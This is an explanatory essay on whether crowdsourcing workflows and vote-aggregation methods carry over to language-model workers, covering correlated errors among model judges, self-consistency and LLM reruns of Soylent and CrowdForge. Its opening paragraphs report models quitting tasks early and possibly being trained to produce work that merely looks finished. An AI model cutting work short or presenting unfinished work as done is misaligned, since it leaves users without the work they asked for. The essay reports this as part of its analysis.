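Models sometimes behave like Lazy Turkers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended its work early when it estimated that it was running out of context, and later versions of Claude planned fewer features when they had no separate planner. Verifiers can also stop early. In about 70 percent of the cases where Zhang and colleagues' system failed to correct an error shared by all ten attempts, it confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed the mistake in a later step.

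Eager Beavers are harder to identify among models. Anthropic described agents that tried to build a whole application at once, and web pages that tended to get more complicated with each round of criticism. But the engineer had asked for a complete application in the first case and ambitious designs in the second, so neither is clearly an example of doing more than was requested.

Bernstein and colleagues thought that lazy and eager workers both wanted to show the requester clearly that they had done the job. Lazy workers settled for any visible change, while eager workers made too many changes. A 2015 version of the paper adds that this isn't limited to paid work, since Wikipedia also has eager editors who introduce errors.

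Find-Fix-Verify didn't change this motive. It limited the damage, but not in every case. The four errors that Crowdproof caught but failed to fix were all in passages with at least one other error. Lazy workers had corrected the most obvious problem and left the rest, as they would have done with a whole paragraph.

A model instance doesn't need to convince anyone to pay it. Training may have rewarded work that looked finished, which could lead to similar behaviour, but none of these experiments tested this. Sonnet 4.5's early stopping, at least, had a different cause from the Lazy Turker's, because it went away when the model was given a fresh context.

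A model's developer can sometimes train away a habit, which a crowdsourcing requester couldn't do with workers. This weakens the case for separating Find from Fix, which Soylent did mainly because lazy workers would choose the easiest errors to fix. If a model can correct a whole paragraph when asked, splitting the job adds handoffs and makes it harder to keep the edits consistent. The 2015 version of the paper acknowledged a similar drawback for people, since a particularly skilled worker had no way to make large changes.

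The case for a separate verifier is stronger because it doesn't depend on the writer being lazy. Even a conscientious writer can misread a source and then build on the mistake. A fresh instance hasn't built on that reading and can use its whole context to look for evidence against it.

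## Repeated answers, votes and estimates of worker ability

Asking several workers the same question and taking a majority vote is a simpler safeguard than a separate check. Soylent's Verify stage used such a vote for opinions about a rewrite. With model instances, a vote takes only a few extra calls. How much it helps depends on how often the workers are right and how often they are wrong on the same questions.

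### What a vote adds

Suppose an odd number of workers, *n*, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is:

*P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n*

Here *k* is the number of workers who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* workers from *n*. With five workers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the sum has three terms:

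- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The majority is right 83.7 percent of the time, rising to 90 percent with nine workers and about 98 percent with 25.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when workers are wrong more often than right. If each of the five is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time.

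### When workers fail on the same questions

Real workers' errors are seldom independent. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much they overlap. Each worker's answers are recorded as a list, with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and ρ is the average correlation between two workers' lists. It is 0 if one worker's mistakes don't make another's any more likely, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Two workers who are each wrong on 30 percent of questions will both be wrong on 9 percent if their errors are independent, and on about 15 percent if ρ is 0.3.

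A formula from survey sampling turns ρ into an effective number of workers:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Averaging the answers of *n* independent workers divides the variance by *n*. A correlation of ρ between each pair of workers' answers multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent workers whose average would vary as much. For 25 answers with a ρ of 0.3, this is 25 / 8.2, or about three.

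| Answers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

However many workers you add, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

It's tempting to put the effective number into the majority-vote formula, but that doesn't work. Anchan and Sen show that ρ and the workers' individual accuracy don't determine how well a large vote will do. Here are two imaginary crowds that are identical on both measures:

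| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are hard | 50% | 20% |
| Each worker's error rate on hard questions | 40% | 60% |
| Each worker's error rate on the others | 0% | 10% |
| Each worker's error rate overall | 20% | 20% |
| ρ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error rate of a very large majority vote | 0% | 20% |

Enough votes will remove every error in crowd A, because most of its workers are right even on the hard questions. Most workers in crowd B are wrong on those questions, and a large vote there is no better than asking one person.

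### How requesters judged their workers

A simple vote counts careful and careless workers equally. Requesters who wanted to do better had to find out which workers were which.

Some requesters used a qualification test, which people had to pass before they could take the job. It showed whether a person could do the task, but someone who passed could still rush through the paid work. Others put test questions with known answers into the job itself, where workers couldn't tell them from the rest. Both methods required someone to establish the right answers first, and a short test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a worker gets 14 out of 20 test questions right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent.

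In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate error rates without knowing any of the answers. They had in mind clinicians recording facts about the same patients, and crowdsourcing researchers later took up the method. It uses the fact that good workers tend to agree with one another. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the answers, often each answer's share of the votes, and then alternates between two steps:

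1. For each item, work out how probable each possible answer is, given what the workers answered and the current estimates of their error rates.
2. Treat those probabilities as partial credit, and use them to re-estimate each worker's error rates and how common each answer is.

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for use with language models. In words, the first step is:

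*probability that k is the true answer ∝ how common k is × each worker's chance of answering as they did if k is true*

Suppose three workers look at a photograph of a bird that is equally likely to be a duck or a goose. By the current estimates, Ann is right 90 percent of the time, and Bob and Carl 60 percent. Ann answers "goose", and the other two answer "duck". If the bird is a goose, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it's a duck, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. "Goose" is therefore four times as likely, with a probability of 80 percent, although most of the workers answered "duck". In the second step, Ann gets credit for 0.8 of a right answer, and Bob and Carl get 0.2 each. Averaging each worker's credit over all the photographs gives new estimates of their accuracy.

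The full model also tracks each kind of mistake separately, since Bob might often call a goose a duck but never call a duck a goose. Requesters can also combine the model with test questions. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled videos, researchers fixed the answers they already knew and took each annotator's starting error rates from those items. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did something similar with 400 human-labelled items to combine the answers of two models. With only two workers, agreement alone can't show which one to believe when they differ.

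Multiplying the workers' chances together is correct only if their errors are independent given the true answer. Identical copies break this assumption completely. For example, Bob and Carl could be replaced with three model instances that always give the same answer and are right 60 percent of the time, while Ann is right 70 percent of the time. If the instances answer "duck" and Ann answers "goose", the formula gives "duck" a probability of 59 percent because it counts one opinion three times. Counting it once would give "goose" 61 percent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example in which the calculation produces the wrong label even though it uses the correct error rates for all three annotators.

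In practice, the estimated error rates would also be wrong. The three instances always agree, so over many photographs the Dawid–Skene method would estimate their error rate as zero. Ann matches them only 54 percent of the time, so the method would rate her as barely better than chance, even though she is the best worker in the group.

### What ability means for a model

Requesters kept a record for each crowd worker because people differ in ability. An AI agent's ability depends on the combination of model, prompt and task. Two instances of one model with the same prompt therefore have the same ability at a given task, and any difference between their records would be due to chance.

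Less testing is needed as a result, because one set of test questions covers every instance, and an instance won't get careless after passing. But the result may no longer apply once somebody changes the model or rewords the prompt, and a high score on one task is weak evidence of ability on another.

Developers still hold votes among instances of a single model by running it several times on the same question and taking the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. This removes errors that vary from run to run. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, though, more runs make that answer more certain to win, as in crowd B. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes among 64 runs with single runs on a benchmark of hard science problems. For small models, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the problems. The harm may be smaller than this suggests,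 because those include problems that the model nearly always got wrong anyway, where the chance could fall only slightly.

Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that the errors they still make are more concentrated, which makes voting less helpful. The study also tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident answers, using eight models and five benchmarks, and weighting did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations.

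### How often models are wrong together

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using three datasets: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models' answers to 14,042 such questions, and 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

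For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs among the 71 models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Pairs among the 349 models did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

These percentages are not values of ρ, which depends on whether two models fail on the same questions, even if they choose different wrong answers. Both kinds of overlap affect a vote, because if the models that fail on a question all choose different wrong answers, the right answer can still get the most votes with less than half the total. Random picking is also a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and the study didn't have people answer the same questions for comparison.

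Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for these factors. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

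Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent models a group of nine was worth. The nine models, from seven families, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. On 1,000 pairs, the correlation between models (ρ) was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The last four models added only 0.2 to that figure.

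The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of the pairs. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than the plain vote, at 70.7 percent. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although you would need test questions to identify that model.

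Some of this overlap comes from the questions themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided human coders, which suggests that the texts or instructions were ambiguous. But when Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item, at least two thirds of the gap between the real vote and an independent one remained.

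On the same data, ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models' answers were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct.

Agreement among models also seems to be weaker evidence than agreement among people. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) checked whether the winning answer's share of the vote matched its chance of being right. In human crowds, the share was usually lower than the chance of being right. When 80 percent of independent people agree, they should be right more than 80 percent of the time. On one set of 800 questions, the average gap between vote share and accuracy was 16.9 points for people and 1.5 points for a crowd of small models. So 80 percent agreement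 among those models meant roughly an 80 percent chance of being right, as you might expect if many of their votes were duplicates.

More capable models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. These are the results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average accuracy | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
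|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models, from three different companies, reached 93.3 percent accuracy by voting. Three independent judges who were each right 92 percent of the time would reach about 98 percent. Adding weaker models more than doubled the effective number of independent judges but made the vote less accurate, so a high effective number isn't worth pursuing for its own sake. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the group of eleven did best, at 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent for the three.

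Shared errors can also mislead anyone who uses such judges to compare two systems. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, there appear to be 1,000 observations. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting each vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once.

### Fifteen models forecast the news

If some models are more independent than others, a designer might let software learn how much each vote should count. Douven (2026) tried this in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* with 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Fifteen models gave a probability for each question without searching the web.

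A model's training data might include the outcome of an older question. Douven therefore ran the main test on 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended, and used the 160 older ones to train two programs to combine the forecasts. One was a small neural network, and the other used logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight.

Douven scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The regression scored 0.241 and the neural network 0.264, and both beat every individual model. A simple average of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313. Answering "50 percent" to every question would score 0.25, so the regression was only slightly better than an uninformed guess, and the simple average was worse.

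The regression tended to give larger weights to models with more independent errors, with a correlation of 0.48, while accuracy made almost no difference. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. These weights are a very different measure of a worker's value from the approval rates on Mechanical Turk. The evidence is thin, though, because with only 15 models the correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

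Testing models on questions with published answers may misjudge them by measuring what they remember. Some models could have seen the outcomes of most of the 208 questions Douven collected first. On those questions, the average forecast of five small models had a 36 percent higher error score than the average forecast of ten large commercial ones. On the 94 newer questions, the difference was 9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth.

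The people betting on Manifold were much better forecasters than the models. At the newest models' training cutoff, the market's error score was 0.132, half the models' average on the same 208 questions. The bettors could follow the news and react to one another's bets, while each model answered alone.

### A million steps without an error

Votes among instances of one model can work extremely well when the errors are the right kind. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a worker who gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

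Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning, and gave each instance a single move to make. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it alone. Each instance returned its move and the resulting position, which became part of the next prompt.

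For each move, instances kept answering until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each instance is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

*1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)*

Suppose *p* is 0.999. With a lead of two votes, about one decision in a million is wrong, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake is 35 percent. With a lead of three, about one decision in a billion is wrong, and that chance rises to 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly. Most moves needed only three votes.

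They also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Such answers often came from instances whose reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The errors were unusually easy to outvote. Each move had exactly one right answer, which followed from the prompt, so a mistake was usually a random slip. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. Each instance saw only the current position, so it couldn't be misled by another instance's confused reasoning. The answers were also so short that software could compare them exactly.

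Voting nearly failed on one move, which took 18 rounds to decide. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, two instances read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Both then made the same illegal move, but they wrote the moved disk at opposite ends of the list. The software compared whole answers, so it counted these two as different and split the wrong votes. If it had compared only the moves, the right answer would have had more difficulty winning.

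A short program can solve this puzzle without any model, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose a task with a known strategy because they wanted to test whether models could follow long instructions reliably. In a smaller experiment, instances also voted on how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This experiment tested a little more than following instructions, but arithmetic also has exact answers that software can compare. Two good outlines for an article rarely match word for word, which is why CrowdForge had workers merge them.

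### Making errors less alike

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it does very little. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible labels and made the models' answers more random, and the effective number of the nine models stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Random variation helped in the Hanoi puzzle because the model's usual answer was right, whereas Kohli's models were often wrong in the same way however they were asked.

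Using a different model usually makes answers more independent than using a different prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, but the 21 judges were still worth only 2.6 independent ones. Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In Kohli's tests, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

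It therefore makes sense to choose models by measuring their errors on test questions. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models from a pool of 32. They replaced up to two members, which ranked in the top six individually, with models that ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were 25 to 56 percent more diverse on a measure related to the effective number, but their accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

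A second model can also overrule a correct answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these "regressions" separately from "rescues", in which a wrong majority answer becomes right. In its tests on competition mathematics, a second model could improve on a weaker model's votes, but the results didn't show that this was better than using the stronger model alone. A designer who has one clearly better model should probably compare it with any mixed panel before paying for the panel.

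More elaborate ways of counting votes have also performed poorly. Hossain and colleagues trained software to choose between a plain majority and three alternatives, based on 100 human-labelled examples. On eight sets of factual questions, it chose the plain majority every time.

Sometimes answers disagree because the question is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* clarified a vague set of instructions, and agreement rose both among people and between people and models. The paper suggests using disagreement between models to find the texts that a person should look at. This is a good use for a cheap panel of models, but it will miss every question on which the models agree and are wrong.

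For those questions, the workers need something from outside their own weights, such as the files and tools that helped the *VeriHarness* judges. A document can still mislead several models at once, but a program that tests the answer directly avoids this. In the Hanoi puzzle, a few lines of code would have rejected the illegal move that kept the vote going for 18 rounds.

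## Crowd workflows rerun with language models as workers

A direct way to test the crowd analogy is to give a model every step of a workflow designed for people. This is harder than replacing people on separate tasks, because each step also has to produce something the next step can use. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) replaced people on separate tasks, repeating two linguistics studies with models in place of the human participants.

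Three research groups ran tests of this kind with the models available in 2023. Those models are now obsolete, so the reasons they failed matter more than their scores.

### Students rebuild seven workflows

In 2023 Tongshuang Wu, the first author of *AI Chains*, taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students rebuilt published crowd workflows. *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes what 20 of them submitted.

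Each student chose one of seven workflows and wrote a prompt for each step, plus a single prompt that asked the model to do the whole job. The model was text-davinci-003, OpenAI's most capable at the time. Students compared the two versions on at least three examples. They chose their own examples and criteria, such as fluency or creativity. Three classmates, who didn't know whose work it was, then rated how correctly the student had reproduced the original workflow.

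| Crowd workflow | Task | Students | Correct copies | Beat a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdForge's partition, map and reduce | Writing an essay | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTool | Writing satire | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Little's iterative workflow | Brainstorming | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sorting by small comparisons | Sorting a list | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify | Shortening text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Turkomatic's price-divide-solve | Writing an essay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
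| Labelling by questions and answers | Labelling the roles of words in a sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These rows cover only 19 students. Ten thought their workflow did better than the single prompt on most of their examples. Every workflow succeeded for at least one student, but the students judged their own results, sometimes on only three examples. One success in three is therefore very weak evidence about Find-Fix-Verify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for much statistical analysis and that the students' effort and expertise varied.

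All four students who copied CrowdForge built essentially the same workflow, but the three who copied Find-Fix-Verify built three different ones. One kept the Verify stage, a vote on the rewrites, another replaced the vote with a step that corrected grammar, and the third left the stage out. The student who replaced the vote said that models don't vary in effort and errors the way human workers do. Wu and colleagues disagree because the same prompt can produce different answers, so a vote could still remove some bad rewrites.

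Other failures came from steps that the original designers had never needed to write down. When CrowdForge's workers turned a set of facts into a paragraph, they left out redundant or irrelevant ones without a separate instruction, but the models tended to keep everything. The student who replicated price-divide-solve got an essay in which the university's mascot was both a Scot and an owl, because two subtasks had returned different answers and the merging step used both.

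HumorTool had a similar problem. It offers eight small tasks for turning a news headline into a joke, and the human workers chose which ones to do and in what order. Only one student built a chain from a subset of the tasks, using four. Others ran all eight, and one found that the instruction to be sarcastic dominated the output and spoiled the joke. Another student's model was good at listing what a headline was about and finding related ideas, but couldn't turn them into anything funny.

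Better models haven't completely solved the merging problem, which was also the weakest stage for the much newer orchestrators in *SwarmBench*.

### A taxonomy, a shorter text and a story

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues started from a wider set of designs. They reviewed 107 papers available by August 2023, 68 about crowdsourcing and 39 about language models. They included only workflows in which one worker's output affects another's input, which excluded simple voting.

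Their design space describes a workflow at three levels. Objectives are what the designer wants, such as accuracy, originality or low cost. Tactics specify who does the work, whether a step generates, evaluates, improves, focuses, partitions or merges, and how the steps connect. Strategies link objectives to tactics. For example, a designer who wants accuracy might choose validation as a strategy and carry it out with a vote, a program that checks the output, or a question to the user.

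Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that the objectives and strategies of crowdsourcing also apply to language models, but that the tactics often have to change. Up to 2023, designers seem to have borrowed steps that partition a job more readily than steps that evaluate or improve earlier work. The first kind was more common in the papers on models, and the second was more common in the crowdsourcing papers.

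They rebuilt three crowd workflows with GPT-3.5 Turbo to see what had to change. The first was Cascade, which sorts a list of items into a tree of categories. Crowd workers suggested categories, picked the best suggestions, and decided which categories fit each item. Software then merged similar categories and deleted very small ones.

Cascade's workers had suggested categories for eight items at a time. The model tried to cover several items with one category, so the new version gave it one item per call. The model's categories were also too broad. Rewording the prompt didn't help, but it helped to have software delete any category whose name contained "and", "or", a comma or a slash.

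On three lists of 67 to 100 nouns, the workflow produced 19 to 24 categories in several levels, while a single prompt produced two to eight in one level. The error rates were similar. The single prompts left out at least one item 84 percent of the time, while the workflow left out none, because software put every item through every step. A program could get this advantage without the whole workflow by comparing a one-prompt taxonomy with the original list and asking the model to place any missing items. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test this repair.

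The language-model version of Find-Fix-Verify divided the Fix stage into separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting. The model sometimes marked phrases that weren't in the text, altered quotations, or wrote "shortened" versions that were longer, so the workflow added software checks for all three errors. Checking grammar mattered less than it had with human workers because the model wrote fluently.

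They then shortened 100 news articles to target lengths of 100 to 500 words. A prompt that just asked for a shorter version produced about 126 words on average. Stating the target length in the prompt worked best for targets close to 100 words, and the workflow was the most accurate for longer ones. The workflow couldn't cut an article down to a brief summary, a limitation Soylent also had with its human workers.

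Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also compared the workflow with a single prompt that told the model to find, fix and verify in one response, which is a more direct test of whether the separate steps are necessary. The prompt's results followed the same pattern as the workflow's but missed the target lengths by more. It took 44 seconds and one call, compared with 105 seconds and about 127 calls for the workflow. Even a 2023 model could therefore get some of the workflow's benefit without any handoffs.

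The model also edited whole sentences more often than the crowd did when shortening text. On the five texts from the original Soylent experiment, the crowd made 42 edits to phrases and 12 to whole sentences, while the model workflow made 12 edits to phrases and 36 to whole sentences. The workflow kept more of the author's voice than a single prompt did, but some transitions were abrupt because separate calls had edited neighbouring passages.

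The third workflow, Mechanical Novel, writes a short story. Workers draft it in scenes, then go through five rounds of suggesting changes, voting on them and rewriting scenes. The original version didn't fit in GPT-3.5 Turbo's context, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reduced the story from six scenes to four and gave the model a summary when it revised a scene. This caused some of the problems in the finished stories. Three stories revealed the same information twice, and one confusingly used "she" for two characters.

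Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk compared stories from the workflow with stories from a single prompt, using the five story ideas from the original experiment:

| Quality | Votes for the workflow | Votes for the single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 137 | 63 |
| Imagery | 124 | 76 |
| Style | 118 | 82 |
| Coherence | 97 | 103 |
| Technical quality | 97 | 103 |
| Plot | 93 | 107 |
| Overall | 112 | 88 |

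The lead in originality is convincing, but the overall result is not, because independent voters with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Length may also have influenced the voters. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had both methods write several variants of each story, the workflow's variants averaged 643 words and the single prompt's averaged 276.

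The workflow had a clearer advantage in that test of variants. The user could tick or untick suggested changes and see the resulting story. Of the suggested changes that appeared in the workflow's stories, 98 percent belonged in the chosen version, compared with 77 percent for the single prompt. The workflow also offered about 20 versions of each story, while the single prompt offered about four. This helps someone who wants to explore alternatives more than someone who wants one good story.

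These gains were expensive:

| Task | Model calls in the workflow | Time, workflow | Time, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Shortening text | 127 | 105 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Story | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds |

Crowds were even slower. Cascade took 43 hours to organise three sets of items, and Soylent took between 44 minutes and eight hours. But a developer would compare the workflow with other ways of using the model, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not give the single prompt a similar budget. For the price of the story workflow, they could have generated hundreds of complete stories and had the model choose among them.

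### Matching records and filling in data

Parameswaran and colleagues worked on narrower tasks with right answers, which makes it easier to see what each addition achieved. When a model dropped words from an alphabetical list, they had it compare each missing word with every word still on the list, twice, reversing the order of the pair the second time. Software then put each missing word where it contradicted the fewest answers. This raised the scores in the three trials from 0.89–0.97 to 0.98–1.00, but placing seven missing words takes about 1,300 comparisons, and an ordinary sorting program would alphabetize the list perfectly for free.

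A more realistic task was deciding whether two citations refer to the same publication. On 5,742 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 95 percent of the time when it said two citations matched, but it found only half of the real matches. Crowdsourcing researchers had dealt with missed matches by inferring them from other answers. If A matches C and C matches B, then A must match B, even if a worker who compared A and B directly said otherwise.

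For each citation in a pair, software looked up the two most similar citations, and the model compared all of them with one another. If the model had answered "no" for the original pair but a chain of matches connected them, the software changed the answer to "yes". This raised the share of real matches found from 50 to 59 percent, but the share of reported matches that were correct fell from 95 to 92 percent, because a single false match can link two unrelated groups of citations. The method can also require up to 15 comparisons per pair instead of one.

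The last experiment was about filling in missing values, and it included a test of better prompting. One method used no language model. It found the three most similar records and copied their most common value. A hybrid copied the value only if all three records agreed, and otherwise asked Anthropic's Claude. Parameswaran and colleagues ran the model and the hybrid with and without three worked examples in the prompt:

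| Method | Restaurants: accuracy | Restaurants: tokens | Products: accuracy | Products: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records only | 73.3% | 0 | 67.7% | 0 |
| Model only | 59.3% | 5,676 | 81.5% | 3,640 |
| Hybrid | 84.9% | 2,838 | 87.7% | 1,624 |
| Model only, with examples | 89.5% | 15,910 | 92.3% | 11,505 |
| Hybrid, with examples | 89.5% | 7,955 | 87.7% | 5,133 |

Without examples in the prompt, the hybrid greatly improved accuracy and halved the number of tokens. Adding three examples to the prompt improved accuracy even more than the hybrid had. Some of the model's earlier mistakes had only been in format, such as "TomTom" where the answer key had "Tom Tom", and the examples presumably showed it what to write. With the examples in place, the hybrid still halved the number of tokens but no longer improved accuracy, which fell by nearly five percentage points on the products.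 Testing the workflow only against the weaker prompt would therefore have overstated its benefit.

### Wording, variety and format

Parameswaran and colleagues thought that small changes in wording affected models much more than people. The difference may be smaller than that, since the review by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues includes crowdsourcing studies in which minor changes to the instructions had dramatic effects. But models and people seem to have trouble with different instructions. One of Wu's students had to experiment with "fragment", "clause" and "substring" to get the model to mark the right text. Another asked the model to look for several kinds of writing problem at once, and it concentrated on spelling and missed the wordy passages. People can often tell which of several demands matters most, but these models had to be told in the prompt.

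The evidence on variety is contradictory. Little's workers tended to stay close to the ideas they had already seen. Students who rebuilt the workflow with a language model got the same result at first, but found that a one-sentence instruction could fix it. One student told the model that the earlier ideas were low-quality examples to avoid, and another asked for something different. Wu and colleagues doubt that such a simple instruction would work on people.

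When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reran Mechanical Novel with a language model, the model kept making generic suggestions, such as adding more detail. They listed earlier suggestions as banned, but the new ones seemed to resemble them even more. They suspected that the prompt was too long and combined two tasks. They then let the model make suggestions freely and used separate calls to reject any that were repetitive, already in the story, or not worded as suggestions. Only 57 of 100 suggestions passed.

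Both accounts are anecdotal, and the tasks were different. Avoiding a few earlier ideas is easier than avoiding them while also thinking about a whole story. Checking afterwards is probably safer, although it wastes a lot of output and can't add an idea that the model never generates.

Many of the difficulties with format arose because the students had copied the crowd workflows' instructions but not their interfaces. Soylent's workers marked a passage by selecting it with the mouse, so they couldn't mark words that weren't there. Other requesters used menus and short answer boxes. A model that just receives text has no such restrictions. One student's model returned heavily rewritten sentences, which were hard to put back into the document, until the prompt required each segment to be present in the text. In one answer, a model used by Parameswaran and colleagues first classified two citations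 as different, then explained why, and finally classified them as the same.

They also reported that models had become reliable at producing structured formats such as JSON, so this difficulty was already shrinking when their paper came out in 2024. But valid JSON can still have the wrong content, such as a phrase that isn't in the document. One line of code can check for this.

### Whether stronger models still need the workflow

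Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected better models to need less division of the work. Some of their changes to the workflows are already unnecessary, because a current model can easily take in an entire short story instead of working from a summary. It is harder to say whether one model could take over all the steps.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a formal argument that a single model instance can often replace a multi-agent workflow. If every worker runs on the same model and answers from the same running history, one instance can play each role in turn. At each step it receives the same role instructions and history as the separate worker would have, so it is equally likely to produce any given result.

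This can also take less computation, because the instance can reuse its computations on text it has already processed. If three roles each add 1,000 tokens to a 5,000-token document, separate instances have to process inputs of 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, or 18,000 in total. A single instance processes the original 5,000 and the two additions that later roles need, or 7,000 in total. This saving applies only if separate instances can't share stored computations.

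The argument applies well to a chain like the one in *AI Chains*, where each step builds on the last, but less well to workflows that deliberately keep workers apart. Soylent's five rewriters couldn't see one another's attempts. If one instance wrote all five in a single conversation, its context would contain the first four when it wrote the fifth. To reproduce the original conditions, the developer would have to hide the earlier attempts, which amounts to starting a fresh instance.

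Experiments on standard benchmarks also favour simpler arrangements. A literature review in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reports that automatically designed teams beat a single agent by at most a few points when that agent can answer several times and take a vote. Voting alone also explains most of the gains that researchers attributed to debates between models.

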